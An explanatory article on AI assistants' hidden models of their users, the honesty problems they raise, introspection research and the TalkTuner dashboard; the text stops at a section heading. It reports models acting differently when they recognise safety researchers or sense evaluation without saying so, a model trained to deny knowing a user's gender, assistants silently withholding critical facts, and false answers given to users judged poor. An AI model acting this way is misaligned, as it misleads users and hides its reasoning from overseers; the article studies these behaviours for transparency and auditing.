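# Making an AI assistant's model of its user visible and correctable

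## What is an assistant's model of its user, and why does honesty depend on it?

AI assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude fit their answers to the person asking. To do that, they need an estimate of who the person is, what they want and what they already know. This estimate is the assistant's *user model*, and it consists of everything the assistant has inferred or stored about the person, right or wrong.

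Users rarely see the assistant's estimate of them, though grammar sometimes reveals it. Portuguese speakers usually have to choose a gender for the person they address. *The System Model and the User Model* (Viégas and Wattenberg, 2023) describes a dialogue in which ChatGPT used masculine forms while helping a user choose clothes for a formal event, then switched to feminine forms when she mentioned a dress. Viégas and Wattenberg suspected that the system makes the same guess in English, where the grammar mostly hides it.

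Researchers often write that a model "believes" its user to be a woman or a beginner. In *User Model Extraction via Belief Self-Distillation*, Holmov, Huang and colleagues (2026) use the word for an internal state that shapes what the model writes, so that changing the state changes the output. This usage doesn't require the model to be conscious. Because the belief is a state of the model, the user's real age or job can only be used to check whether the belief is correct, not to find out what it is.

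### Stored text and activations

Part of a user model is ordinary text, which anyone with access to it can read. The product keeps notes about the user and places them in the model's context, the text that the model processes before it answers. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming assistant, adds the e-mail address of a logged-in user's account to this context and collects facts about the user in memory files over time, as Zhong, Raghunathan and colleagues (2026) describe in *User awareness in frontier models*.

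Notes of this kind can go beyond what the user said. *PreCoMem* (2026) describes a memory system for long-running conversations that tells a language model to classify each new item as an explicit event, such as "I bought a car", or an inference, such as "User is materialistic". One test is whether ten people shown the same message would all agree on the fact. Explicit events score between 0.60 and 0.70, and inferences between 0.50 and 0.59. That gap seems narrow, since the two can be wrong in such different ways.

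The rest of the user model exists only in *activations*, the numbers a neural network computes internally while processing text, which people can't understand by looking at them. Early training versions of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian. To find the cause, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, used a tool that turns activations into verbal descriptions. The descriptions suggested that the model represented the user as someone whose first language was "really" Russian. The researchers then found faulty training data that paired prompts translated into English with replies still in the original language.

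Both forms affect every answer, because the model also has to interpret the stored text, and its interpretation does not appear in the file. Zhong and colleagues gave Claude models the names, e-mail addresses and professional backgrounds of 280 people, some real and some invented. When the user appeared to be Amanda Askell, who leads the training of Claude's character, Claude Sonnet 5 was 7.3 percentage points less likely to treat borderline requests as suspicious than when they came from ordinary users. Yet across the main runs, the models explicitly mentioned recognizing the user in their written reasoning in only 0.84% of trials. A user in that position could read the whole memory file and find a name and an employer, but not learn that the model trusted them more.

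### Identity, aims and beliefs

A user model can include who the user is, what they want, and what they know or believe. Holmov and colleagues had three small open models process a conversation and then answer multiple-choice questions about the user. The questions covered thirteen attributes, which are fairly typical of what researchers look for. Gender, continent, education, income and political orientation describe who the user is. Other attributes concern the user's aims, such as whether they mean harm, or whether they want the truth, confirmation or material to persuade someone else.

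The thirteen attributes also include the complexity of the user's reasoning and their trust in AI. These two come closest to describing what the user knows and believes, but neither covers the user's views on the topic being discussed.

When the researchers averaged the models' internal representations over many conversations, they got what they call a default user: male, European, middle-income, apolitical, emotionally neutral and benign. The models were highly confident only about "benign". The researchers think the profile reflects the real chat logs they used, so it may be a product of those logs as much as of the models.

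A user's identity matters to honesty mostly as a clue to what the user believes, which determines whether an answer misleads them. A pharmacist probably knows the maximum safe dose of a common painkiller, so an assistant that infers its user is a pharmacist can reasonably leave out the warning. But a retired teacher who nursed a sick husband may know the dose too, and a pharmacist may be asking about a drug she has never handled.

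There is some evidence that language models represent beliefs of this kind. The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) reports a 2024 experiment by Zhu and colleagues with two small models and stories in which a character holds a false belief. The researchers used *linear probes*, simple classifiers that predict one attribute from a model's activations. The probes could separately recover what the character believed and what was true in the story. Steering the activations along the directions the probes found changed the models' performance on false-belief tasks.

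Kamdar (2025) came closer to the case of a user than work on story characters does, using probes for what the user believed in a conversation of several turns. The probes were right 81.7% of the time, against 57.9% for a baseline that used only word frequencies. When he blocked the model's access to the words in which the user had expressed the belief, the probes' accuracy fell to near chance, while probes for the actual state of the world stayed above 80%. He takes this to mean that the model looks the belief up in the conversation when needed instead of keeping a standing record of it. If so, the model may have nothing to look up when the user never stated a belief, and the assistant would have to rely on proxies.

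### How a true sentence can mislead

Most definitions of honesty for AI systems cover only the speaker. In *Truthful AI* (2021), a system is honest if it says only what it believes, and truthful if all or almost all of its statements are true. *Formalizing the Moral Evaluation of Speech Acts* (2026) combines these two conditions into four categories, including the "erroneous lie", a true statement that the speaker believes is false. None of the four categories refers to what the hearer thinks.

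*Belief-relative honesty* sets a different test: does the statement move this listener, with the beliefs they actually hold, toward the truth?

Suppose an unsafe product has passed a safety test, and the assistant truthfully tells two users, "The product passed its safety test." Both users start out 50% sure that the product is safe, and both think that safe products pass 95% of the time. The novice assumes that only 10% of unsafe products pass, while the expert knows that 90% do.

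Bayes' rule gives the probability each of them should assign to the product being safe after hearing the sentence. With even starting odds, that probability is the pass rate for safe products divided by the sum of the pass rates for safe and unsafe products.

| | Novice | Expert |
|---|---|---|
| Belief beforehand that the product is safe | 50% | 50% |
| Assumed pass rate, safe products | 95% | 95% |
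| Assumed pass rate, unsafe products | 10% | 90% |
| Calculation | 0.95 / (0.95 + 0.10) | 0.95 / (0.95 + 0.90) |
| Belief afterward that the product is safe | about 90% | about 51% |

The novice is now nearly certain of something false. The expert's belief has also moved in the wrong direction, but only by a little over one percentage point. Belief-relative honesty therefore comes in degrees, and any judgment of whether an answer is honest has to tolerate small shifts in the wrong direction.

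Neither user reasoned badly; the novice applied the rule correctly but misunderstood what the test was. Formal models of communication allow for this kind of mistake. In *Evaluating & Reducing Deceptive Dialogue From Language Models with Multi-turn RL* (2025), a listener combines prior beliefs with assumptions about what the speaker would say in each possible situation. *Cross-Disciplinary Taxonomy and Modeling of Misunderstanding Generation, Amplification, and Detection* (2026) models a similar listener, who can become highly confident in the wrong interpretation.

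The example also shows how specific a user model has to be. An assistant could correctly record both users as "undecided about whether the product is safe" and miss the difference between them. It needs to record how much each user thinks a pass shows about the product's safety.

An assistant usually needs a user model because any answer rests on far more background than it can state, and choosing what to leave out requires guessing what the listener already knows. In this example, the assistant could do without one, and the right policy is to add "but nine in ten unsafe products pass too" for everyone. The novice, if she believed it, would then end at 51%, like the expert.

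How badly each user has been misled depends on the point of comparison. The economist Joel Sobel (2019), in *Lying and Deception in Games*, calls a message deceptive if another message the speaker could have sent would have left the listener with beliefs closer to the truth. By that standard the bare sentence deceives the novice, because the assistant could have sent the longer one. It also deceives the expert if the assistant knows that the product is unsafe and the expert would believe the assistant if it said so.

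*Truth and Deception* (Bertomeu and Cheynel, 2026) measures deception by the gap between the belief a message produces and the speaker's own estimate. An assistant that knows only the result and the true pass rates would itself estimate 51%, so it deceives the novice by 39 points and the expert not at all. The novice is badly misled on either measure.

Bertomeu and Cheynel also explain why rules tend to target literal falsehood. An enforcer can compare a statement with the shared meaning of its words, but to judge deception it must find out what someone understood and did, which is harder. In their model, a heavier penalty for literal untruth reduces exaggeration but makes messages less informative, and a heavier penalty for deception does the reverse. The result assumes a single rational receiver who expects the exaggeration and discounts it, whereas an assistant answers both novices and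 experts, who discount exaggeration differently.

### Mistake or deception

Suppose the assistant knows how weak the test is but still gives the novice the bare sentence. If it took her for an expert, it expected the sentence to change almost nothing, and it misled her by mistake. If it correctly identified her as a novice and expected her to end up at 90%, it misled her on purpose, even though the sentence was true. *From Hallucination to Scheming* (2026), a taxonomy of deception by language models, lists technically true statements that mislead through framing or selective emphasis as a separate mechanism from fabrication and omission.

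Someone reading the transcript cannot tell the two cases apart, because the six words are the same and the novice was misled both times. The cases differ in the assistant's model of the user, which the reader cannot see.

Researchers working on dialogue systems faced a version of this problem long before chatbots. *Eliminating deceptions and mistaken belief to infer conversational implicature*, from the late 1990s, considers a program that hears a claim it takes to be false. The program ascribes an intention to deceive if it holds that the speaker also disbelieves the claim, and an honest mistake if it holds that the speaker sincerely believes it. In the product example, the possible mistake is about the listener rather than the world, which makes it even harder to spot from outside.

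Outsiders can sometimes infer what an assistant has stored about a user from its ordinary answers. *Inferring Hidden User Models from the Behavior of Personalized LLM Agents* (2026) tests a method for doing this, called UMPeek. When a request for lesser-known places in Iceland produced a list of camera-friendly spots, UMPeek recovered a stored interest in travel photography. This worked because the interest had changed the answer in a distinctive way. The statement "The product passed its safety test" has no such distinctive feature, so an audit based on that example would need either many more conversations or some access to the user model itself.

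Better user models should make assistants less likely to mislead users by accident, but *Language Models Model Us* points out that sustaining a sophisticated deception also requires a strong model of the listener and their beliefs.

### Showing, reading, asking

There are three ways to reveal or check the hidden guess. A company can show users a *profile page* that lists, in words, the facts and conclusions the product has stored about them. Researchers can estimate the user model from activations and display the estimate as a *readout*. Or the assistant can ask the user a *clarifying question* before it answers, such as "Do you know how often unsafe products pass this test?" In the example, the question looks like the best of the three, provided the novice doesn't overrate her own knowledge. A profile page would help only if the product had already stored a note about whether she knew this.

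The idea of displaying what a chatbot has inferred about its user owes much to a 2023 essay by Viégas and Wattenberg. They argued that a system as complicated as a chatbot should have instruments, just as cars have gas gauges and ovens have thermometers. They proposed a dashboard beside the conversation with live information on the network's model of the user (the User Model) and its model of itself (the System Model). The System Model might show, for instance, whether the chatbot is currently producing fiction or fact.

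The proposal rests on two conjectures. The first is that neural networks contain interpretable models of the world they deal with. The best evidence at the time came from small cases, such as a network that learned to represent an Othello board from transcripts of moves alone. The second is that simplified readings from these models would help ordinary users. The essay acknowledges that the opposing view, that language models are a haphazard collection of statistics, is plausible. It calls its argument "tentative and untested", and its authors had run no user studies and found no specific evidence of a User Model in any large system.

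They did not expect the readings to be accurate, and thought this was a reason to show them. The cars on a Tesla's display sometimes jump between lanes at a stop light, which reminds the driver that the system's picture of the road is imperfect. Similarly, a reading that wavered between "adult" and "child" could alert the user to something that needs clarifying. They were less sure about what to display. Gender is sometimes relevant, but automated guesses about it cause problems of their own, and a programmer might not enjoy seeing the system's estimate of her skill. But they thought a sign that the system was judging the user negatively should be shown as a warning, like a car's low-fuel light.

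Viégas and Wattenberg's laboratory had built a first working dashboard by the time they revised the essay as *Dashboards for AI* (2025). *What Kind of User Are You?* (Chen, Wu and colleagues, 2025) supports the conjecture about user models, reporting consistent evidence of an interpretable user model in several open-weight chatbots, whose parameters anyone can download.

A more recent proposal, the "Latent Mirror" in *Neural Representations as New Modes of Interactivity* (2026), would let people question the system about what it has inferred and suppress assumptions they reject. It might show a user that the system has inferred a chronic health condition, along with the one passing remark about a symptom behind that inference.

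These designs mostly concern who the user is and what they want. Viégas and Wattenberg say the user's mental state could be an important part of the User Model, but they expect critical pieces of the model to be more down-to-earth, like age or nationality. *Neural Representations as New Modes of Interactivity* lists preferences, goals, emotional cues and interaction patterns. Showing this kind of information may be enough when a user wants advice on what to wear, but the novice would need to see what the assistant assumes she knows about the test.

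## Will an assistant say what it has inferred about you?

The easiest way for the novice to find out what the assistant assumes about her is to ask. Suppose she types, "How much do you think I know about safety tests?", and it replies that she seems new to the subject. This reply isn't a record of the assumption behind the earlier answer, though it may match that assumption and may well be true.

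A language model composes each reply from everything in its context, including the user's question and its own earlier answers. If those answers used simple words, it can conclude, as any reader could, that they were written for a beginner. Nothing guarantees that this conclusion draws on the internal state that produced the simple words. *Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models?* (Comșa and Shanahan, 2025) argues that a model wasn't introspecting when it described the process behind its own creative writing. The paper does accept one minimal case of introspection, in which a model correctly inferred its own temperature, the setting that controls how random its word choices are.

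However, a model can sometimes access its earlier activations. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Lindsey (2026) inserted an out-of-place word, "bread", into a reply by Claude Opus 4.1. When asked about it, the model called the word an accident. But when he also injected a representation of "bread" into the activations from before the reply, the model accepted the word as intended.

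Lindsey sets four conditions for a genuine self-report. The report must be accurate and depend causally on the state it describes. That dependence must run inside the model, not through text the model has already written. The model must also represent the state as its own before putting it into words. The reply to the novice could easily be accurate and still come from rereading the conversation.

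When an assistant doesn't mention an inference, it may still disclose it if the user asks directly. It may instead be concealing the inference because of its training or instructions, in which case it will deny having made it or refuse to answer. Or it may have no access to the inference, in which case it will answer with a plausible guess that the user can't tell from a real report.

### The user awareness study

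In August 2026, Zhong and colleagues published a study of "user awareness", a model's ability to infer who it is talking to and act on that inference. They supplied the study's 280 identities through Claude Code, using the account's e-mail address, the name of the working folder and a memory file.

The identities were divided into four groups of 70: well-known AI figures, invented people with the same employers, celebrities from outside AI, and invented members of the US public. The invented AI employees had the same names as the invented members of the public, so any difference between those two groups comes from the employer. Any further difference between the invented employees and the well-known figures suggests that the name was recognized.

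Claude did four tasks in which the user's identity should not matter. It predicted its own behavior in ethical dilemmas, estimated its chance of solving very hard exam questions, graded an assistant's answers, and handled borderline requests. Claude received the same items for every identity, about 100 per task.

Claude was on average 1.4 percentage points less confident in its own behavior with the well-known AI figures than with the general public. It put its chance of solving the hard problems 1.5 points lower, and its grades were 0.11 points lower out of 10. With the invented employees, the results shifted in the same direction, but less.

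These effects are small on average and concentrated in a few people. For Amanda Askell, Claude's confidence in its own behavior fell by 5.0 points, nearly eight standard deviations outside the spread among ordinary users. Safety researchers made up 23 of the 280 identities but eight of the ten with the largest overall effects. The figures probably overstate how much identity matters in an assistant's ordinary work, because the team chose tasks that had shown an effect in a pilot. Other tasks, such as judging whether a transcript contained cheating, showed none.

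Claude's written reasoning mentioned recognizing the user in 118 of 14,066 trials (0.84%), according to a second model that searched for explicit mentions. Only summaries of Claude Sonnet's reasoning were available, so some mentions may have been lost. But the effect doesn't seem to depend on written reasoning. When the team switched reasoning off, the drop in confidence for the well-known figures shrank only slightly, from 1.3–1.5 points to 1.1–1.3.

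Claude's confidence also fell when the memory file plainly described someone's job, saying that an invented Anthropic employee "red-teams deployed Claude assistants for misaligned behavior". This time Claude was much more open in its reasoning. For some identities, it discussed being under evaluation in 48% of responses and the user's identity in 25%. Switching reasoning off reduced this drop in confidence far more than in the previous case. A user model can therefore influence behavior either through the written reasoning or without it, and someone reading the reasoning can only catch the first kind of influence.

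Zhong and colleagues then compared Askell with four invented users on 24 models from six families. With Askell as the user, 22 models showed lower confidence and 21 or 22 gave lower grades, depending on how the team presented the answer to be graded. Between 12 and 16 of these drops remained statistically significant after correction for multiple tests, and no model showed a significant increase.

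Mentions of the user were mostly less common in newer models' reasoning traces. They appeared in 64% of traces from GLM-4.6 and 30% from Claude Opus 4.5, but in under 3% from the latest GPT and Claude models. Gemini 3.5 Flash was an exception at 63%. The identities with the largest effect also varied by model. When all 280 were run on GLM-5.2, Eliezer Yudkowsky had the largest effect and Askell ranked 45th.

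The study shows that models don't mention the inference, but it doesn't show why. When the team asked Claude Sonnet 4.6 what it knew about the user, it recalled specific public achievements for 61% to 71% of the famous people whose name and background it had. A direct question can therefore reveal the model's inference about who you are. It is harder to say whether it can also reveal that your name lowered a grade, since the model would have to work out how it would have graded for someone else.

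### Influences that never reach the user

Ordinary personal attributes can also shift a decision without appearing in the reasoning. In *Biases in the Blind Spot*, Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026) had Claude Sonnet 4 decide on 2,500 loan applications in two versions that differed only in the applicant's religion. It approved applicants from minority religions 3.7 percentage points more often. Where religion changed the decision, the reasoning cited it in only 12.4% of responses. In one pair, the model called the debt-to-income ratio an insurmountable concern for one applicant but decided that good credit outweighed the same ratio for the other.

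The applicant in these tests is a third party, not the user, and the models openly cited many of the other attributes tested. Still, a reader who saw only one of the two loan decisions would find its stated reason sensible.

Sometimes a model's reasoning shows that it is withholding information because of the user, but its answer doesn't disclose this. *Remembered as Brief* (Cahyono, 2026) tested five models on 100 everyday decisions, with saved notes about the user in their context. When the notes described the user as anxious and bad with numbers, DeepSeek V4 Pro explicitly decided to leave information out because of the user in 61% to 78% of its reasoning traces, compared with 1% when the notes were neutral. For GPT-6 Luna and GLM-5.3 Flash the figure was about 1%, although GLM's traces had a median length of just 11 words. In a separate condition, the notes said only that the user preferred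 short, simple answers, and 78% to 96% of the answers that dropped a critical fact gave no sign that anything was missing.

A model can learn to disclose what influenced its answer, but it has to be trained to do so where the user will read it. *Did the Model Use That?* (Zhou, Sang and colleagues, 2026) tested eleven leading models on questions for which the user had already suggested an answer. The models had to end each response with a line naming whatever they had relied on. The researchers then reran each question four times without the suggestion. They counted the suggestion as influential if the model had adopted the suggested answer but gave it at most once in the reruns.

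Nine of the eleven models credited influential suggestions in only 1% to 31% of cases. GPT-5 mini did so in 71%, but it also credited the user in 65% of cases where the suggestion had made no difference, so its acknowledgments were little help in telling which suggestions had influenced it.

Zhou and colleagues then trained a small model, Qwen3-8B, to acknowledge influence in its reasoning. Its accuracy reached 0.74 in the reasoning but stayed at chance, 0.50, in the final answers. Training the final line directly, with labels from the reruns, raised accuracy in the answers from 0.49 to 0.86.

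Some of this carried over to users' claims of expertise, which the training had not covered, and accuracy there rose from 0.68 to 0.79. This is the closest these experiments come to testing a user model. But the method works by removing a piece of text and running the question again, and an impression the model has built up from a whole conversation is much harder to remove.

### Denials and refusals

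A language model can act on an inference about its user while giving a sincere-sounding denial that it has made one. In *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned a small model on conversations whose answers all suited a user of one gender, and also trained it to deny knowing the user's gender. The model then answered gender-dependent questions to suit that gender, but told a user who asked that it had no information about their gender. The researchers built this behavior on purpose to study how auditors might uncover it, so the result does not show that commercial assistants issue such denials.

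OpenAI trained GPT-4o to decline to infer attributes such as gender or ethnicity from a speaker's voice. *The Model Hears You* (2025) reports that GPT-4o refused every direct request to identify gender, across 43 synthetic voices, two scenarios and three prompts. The policy makes sense because such automated guesses can do harm. But a user who gets a refusal can't tell whether the model is withholding a guess or hasn't made one.

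### Can models report their own states?

Experiments on this question have produced conflicting results, and most of them concern a model's own dispositions, or states that researchers have planted in it, rather than its inferences about a user.

Lindsey injected concepts into Claude's activations and asked whether it noticed anything unusual. At the best settings, Opus 4 and 4.1 detected and named the concept about 20% of the time, and he calls the ability "highly unreliable". *A mechanistic study of language model introspection* (2026) applies his four conditions to a similar task. It finds that, before answering, models process information about an internal disturbance and regulate whether to express it.

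Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, doubt that success on such tasks amounts to introspection. They pushed four open models toward a concept through the prompt alone, and the models often reported that someone had tampered with their activations, which suggests that they detect something odd without recognizing its source. In another kind of test, models had to predict labels derived from their own activations, and simple classifiers given only the input did just as well.

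That criticism applies especially to user models. Nearly everything an assistant infers about a user comes from text, so rereading that text will often produce the same guess. Accuracy alone therefore can't show that the assistant used its earlier state.

A model can also contain information that doesn't appear in its answers. Rubin, Timmel and colleagues (2026), in *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection*, disturbed a model's activations at one of nine sentences and asked the model which one. Early in the model's training, a linear probe found the right sentence 98.3% of the time, while the model's own answers were at chance, 11.1%. By the end of training the model reached 89.6%, but only 37.7% if the disturbance was applied a few layers later. The comparison favored the probe, which had labeled examples to learn from while the model had none. Such gaps are one reason to check a model's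 answers against a *decoder*, a language model trained to answer questions about another model's activations.

Asking a model how it would behave works poorly too. In *Strangers to Themselves*, Blandfort and Pawar (2026) compared models' predictions of their own behavior with their measured behavior on nine evaluations, such as how often a model abandons a correct answer when the user pushes back. The correlation was 0.04. It rose to 0.24 when the models saw the exact test questions, but asking about "capable AI agents in general" did as well, at 0.28. The models also predicted lower rates of harmful behavior for themselves than for a generic agent. If the same bias affects reports about users, an assistant will tend to understate any unfavorable view it has of you.

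Models that acquired new preferences through fine-tuning have done better at reporting them. In *Self-Interpretability* (2025), models could report how much weight they gave to different features of a choice, and training them to do this also made their reports more accurate for preferences they already had. *Identifying Introspection From the Inside* (2026) found that a model with 32 billion parameters learned to report accurately without explicit training in self-report. Its score for faithful reporting rose from about 0.25 to 0.83 between two checkpoints, while its score for decisions rose only from 0.82 to 0.92. Models with 4 and 8 billion parameters had negative scores for faithful reporting.

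*Me, Myself, and π* (2026) goes further and concludes that frontier models have privileged access to their own policies, meaning access that an outside observer lacks. The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* calls the overall evidence mixed. Even the favorable results mostly concern stable habits that a model acquired in training, whereas it forms its guess about a user during the conversation.

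The closest test of models' reports about users is *Verbalizing LLMs' assumptions to explain and control sycophancy* (Cheng, Sieh and colleagues, 2026). The researchers asked models to state their assumptions about people seeking personal advice, and the most common two-word phrase was "seeking validation". They then trained probes to predict scores for such assumptions from the activations of two Llama models. Steering the models along the probes' directions made replies more or less flattering, so the stated assumptions are connected to something that shapes the replies.

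Cheng and colleagues caution that this doesn't identify a single internal assumption. The smaller Llama's activations support their caution, because they matched the larger Llama's statements about the user better than they matched its own. Asking a model for its assumptions could also change the behavior under study, since models sometimes gave more sycophantic replies just after stating them.

### Expectations formed before the conversation

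An assistant may also have a view of its users before they type anything. In *Social Priors*, Kumar, Eilender and Anderson (2026) fine-tuned copies of Qwen3-32B on four sets of synthetic documents built from the same 1,625 scenarios of AI use. The sets differed in the main motive they gave users: helping others, exploiting others, advancing their own legitimate goals, or just getting the task done.

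The copy given text about exploitative users inferred bad intentions from 78% of harmless requests, while the others did so for at most 2%. In a trust game, each copy had $10 and could send part of it to another player. The amount sent was tripled, and the other player could return some of it. When the other player had returned little in ten recorded exchanges, the distrustful copy sent $0.08 to a person but $7.19 to a random device with the same record.

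The distrustful model also behaved badly. In a simulated fishery, groups of four unmodified agents and one distrustful agent exhausted the fish stock in all 15 runs. When the fifth agent had instead been given text about helpful users, 14 of 15 groups lasted the full year.

Some of this distrust appeared when Kumar and colleagues directly asked the models to describe people seeking advice. Of the distrustful copy's descriptions, 36% involved manipulation, deception or the like, compared with 8% or less for the others. A user who read such a description would at least know that something was wrong, but not that the suspicion came from training documents and had nothing to do with her.

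In the trust game, after ten fair exchanges with someone described as a user of AI assistants, the distrustful copy sent $3.70 and the copy trained on helpful users sent about $8.60. When asked how much they would get back if they sent the full $10, both answered about $15. Their *revealed beliefs*, the views of the user that their choices imply whatever they say when asked, seem to differ even though their stated expectations don't.

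Most of the main results held for a second model, OLMo-3.1-32B. Its distrustful copy also sent more to the device ($3.50) than to a person with the same poor record ($1.50). But OLMo's trusting copy sent the device even more ($6.50), whereas Qwen's trusting copy had sent it less than the distrustful one. OLMo's choices also didn't match its forecasts. The distrustful copy sent a stranger less than the trusting copy did ($1.10 against $3.40), even though it expected slightly more money back.

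## What did the first dashboard show, and how did people respond?

An assistant's own account of its user is unreliable, so a dashboard has to get its information from the model's activations. In June 2024 a Harvard team led by Yida Chen, with Viégas and Wattenberg as advisers, released TalkTuner, a prototype that does this. It ran on LLaMa2Chat-13B, a 13-billion-parameter chatbot from Meta that is very weak by today's standards. The team worried about "sandbagging", where a chatbot gives worse answers to people who seem less educated. They expected users to benefit from being able to see and change the inferences behind such behavior.

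TalkTuner shows four demographic attributes of the user: age, gender, education and socioeconomic status. The novice from the safety-test example might learn from it that the chatbot took her for a college graduate, but she would not learn what it assumed she knew about the test.

### How TalkTuner reads the user model

Training a linear probe requires conversations labeled with the user's attributes, which ordinary chat logs rarely have. The team therefore had GPT-3.5 and LLaMa2Chat itself write 13,900 conversations in which one side played a user with a given attribute, such as an older adult. The data originally included non-binary users, but the team dropped the category because the generated conversations mixed up gender identity and sexual orientation, according to Chen's project page, *Demo of our TalkTuner system*. As a result, the dashboard can only classify a user's gender as male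 or female.

The team appended the words "I think the age of this user is", or the same words with another attribute, to the end of each conversation and recorded the activations at that point. The next word would be an age, so whatever the model has inferred about age should be easy to find there. The method is close to asking the chatbot directly, except that the answer comes from the activations rather than from a written reply.

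At any one layer of LLaMa2Chat-13B, the activations at a given word are a list of 5,120 numbers, *x*. The probe for a category such as "older adult" is another list of 5,120 numbers, *w*, and it computes

*p* = σ(*w* · *x*), where σ(*z*) = 1 / (1 + e^(−*z*)).

The product *w* · *x* multiplies the two lists number by number and adds up the results. The function σ turns that total into a value between 0 and 1. A total of 0 becomes 0.5, and a total of 2 becomes about 0.88. Training adjusts *w* until *p* is high for conversations with an older adult and low for all others. Each category has its own probe, so age has four, one each for children, adolescents, adults and older adults.

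On synthetic conversations held out from training, the probes identified the right category 98% of the time for age, 97% for socioeconomic status, 96% for education and 94% for gender.

### How it changes the user model

The same arithmetic works in reverse. To make the chatbot treat someone as an older adult, TalkTuner replaces *x* with

*x*′ = *x* + *N* × *w*,

where *N* sets the strength of the push. The probe's total then goes up by *N* times the squared length of *w*, so the reading at that layer is bound to move toward "older adult". Whether the answers change too is something the team had to find out by experiment.

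They made this addition in layers 20 to 29 of the model's 40 while the chatbot was writing its reply, and did not change the text of the conversation. As they increased *N* for "upper class", the chatbot recommended increasingly expensive New York apartments and cars.

The probes that read the user model most accurately were not the best at steering it. The team therefore trained a second set, the control probes, on activations from the end of the user's own message. These were slightly less accurate at reading the user model, at 91% to 96%, but had more effect on the answers. A likely reason is that the reading probes learn patterns that appear when the model is finishing a sentence about someone's age, which it isn't doing when it answers a question about clothes. As a result, the dashboard uses one set of vectors to calculate its percentages and another to apply the user's corrections.

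To test the control probes, the team wrote 30 questions for each attribute. Steering changed the answers as intended for 93% to 100% of the questions, depending on the attribute.

### The interface and the flights to Hawaii

The dashboard sits beside the chat and shows a percentage for each category, updated after every turn. In *Inside the Black Box*, an account of the project from Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, Weaver (2025) writes that even "Hi, how are you?" can move the age reading, and that mentioning a transistor radio might change it to "older adult". The user can pin a value and have the chatbot rewrite its last answer. In the team's demonstration, pinning "male" made the suggested clothes more masculine.

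Pinning is useful even to users the dashboard already reads correctly, because it shows them what the chatbot would have told someone else. In one of the team's examples, a user asked about getting to Hawaii. With socioeconomic status set to low, the chatbot said there were no direct flights. Wattenberg told Weaver that the same system "gives diametrically opposed answers depending solely on who the user is".

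This is plainly bias, since poorer users get worse information, and it is also dishonest. An assistant that thinks its user is short of money can reasonably recommend a cheaper flight with a stop, and it could say that direct flights exist but usually cost more. But the user's income doesn't affect which flights the airlines operate, and someone who believes the false answer may plan a longer journey because of it. Giving everyone the same false answer would remove the bias, but it would still be dishonest.

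The flight answer is false, and anyone can check it against a timetable. The safety-test answer was harder to judge because the assistant misled the novice with a true sentence, so we had to know what she believed. The dashboard also shows what caused the false flight answer. It is less clear whether the model "lied", in the sense of writing something it represented as false, because strong steering can also just make a model less accurate. And because the researchers set the user's status themselves, we can't tell from this example how often the chatbot would give the same answer to someone whose messages only hinted at a low income.

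Commercial chatbots of the time also treated users differently depending on who they seemed to be. In *ChatGPT Doesn't Trust Chargers Fans*, Li, Chen and Saphra (2024) gave GPT-3.5 invented user biographies and then asked it for censored or illegal information. The model refused more often when the user was young, female or Asian-American. It also tended to refuse requests to argue for a political position that the user would probably dislike. The user's favorite American football team also affected refusals, apparently because the model inferred the fan's politics from it. Users can see a refusal, though not the reason for it, whereas the Hawaii answer looks like ordinary travel advice.

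### What the participants thought

The team tested TalkTuner on 19 people, most of them highly educated. They used three versions of the chatbot: one with no dashboard, one that displayed the readings, and one that also let them change the values.

The dashboard's readings became more accurate as conversations went on. After six turns, they were right about participants' age, gender and education 78% of the time on average, a figure that excludes socioeconomic status. Over all turns, the readings were right 70.4% of the time for men and 58.6% for women.

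*Demo of our TalkTuner system* reports that eight participants said they were surprised that the chatbot had a user model at all or that it was so accurate. Nine found the dashboard engaging, and eleven enjoyed it and wanted to use it again. Seven said the dashboard made the chatbot more transparent.

Participants trusted the chatbot more when the readings described them correctly, but their trust often fell when the dashboard helped them discover stereotyped behavior, such as shorter and less detailed answers for women than for men. The loss of trust seems justified, since they had learned something bad about the answers. The increase is harder to defend, because a chatbot that has correctly guessed your age can still give you poor advice, and it can use the guess to tailor that advice in ways you wouldn't want.

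Some participants were uncomfortable. One pointed out that a person of low socioeconomic status might not like having to select "low" by hand. Another disliked an AI analyzing them behind the screen. But one participant told the researchers that if the user model was going to be there anyway, they would "rather see it and be able to adjust it".

The inferences also have commercial value. In an example Weaver quotes from the Harvard law professor Jonathan Zittrain, a car dealership's AI assistant chats with a customer and forms a good estimate of how much they are ready to spend. The probes that would let TalkTuner show the customer that estimate could also show it to the dealer. Zittrain wants the companies that operate these models to tell people what the models "believe" about them and to let people correct mistakes.

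### How good were the readings?

The 78% figure is less impressive than it sounds. Weaver describes the 19 participants as students. If all of them were adults at college, a display that always showed "adult" and "college" and guessed gender at random would average about 83% (100% for age, 100% for education and 50% for gender). The real participants were probably a little more varied, but a group like this can hardly test whether the probes recognize a child or someone who left school early. With only 19 participants, the gap between men and women is also based on just a handful of people in each group.

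The accuracy on synthetic conversations has a different problem. Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, tested how much of that accuracy he could get without looking inside the model. He trained simple classifiers on the TalkTuner team's published conversations, using only the frequency of certain words, pairs of words and short strings of letters.

| Attribute | Most common category | Words alone | Reading probe | Control probe |
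|---|---|---|---|---|
| Age | 25% | 98% | 98% | 96% |
| Gender | 50% | 92% | 94% | 91% |
| Education | 33% | 97% | 96% | 93% |
| Socioeconomic status | 33% | 96% | 97% | 95% |

The first column of figures gives the accuracy of always guessing the most common category. Classifiers based on word counts did about as well as the reading probes on every attribute, and slightly better than the control probes. They did just as well when given only the user's messages, so the clues are in what the role-played user writes. Some of these clues are quirks of the model that wrote the conversations. When Garg trained the classifiers on text from GPT-3.5 and tested them on text from LLaMa2Chat, accuracy fell to 90% for socioeconomic status, 88% for age and 76% for gender.

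A language model told to play an older adult will mention retirement and grandchildren, and a word counter can detect that as easily as a probe can. Garg therefore concludes that the published accuracies don't establish whether LLaMa2Chat has a user model. To find out, researchers would need conversations in which the wording doesn't reveal the attribute.

This matters because the dashboard is meant to show what the model itself has inferred about the user. If guessing people's ages were enough, a word counter could do it with very little computation. The steering experiments are better evidence of what the model has inferred, because adding the vectors changed its answers. They don't show whether the model relies on the same vectors when nobody is steering it, and that would need further tests.

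### Is an imprecise instrument still useful?

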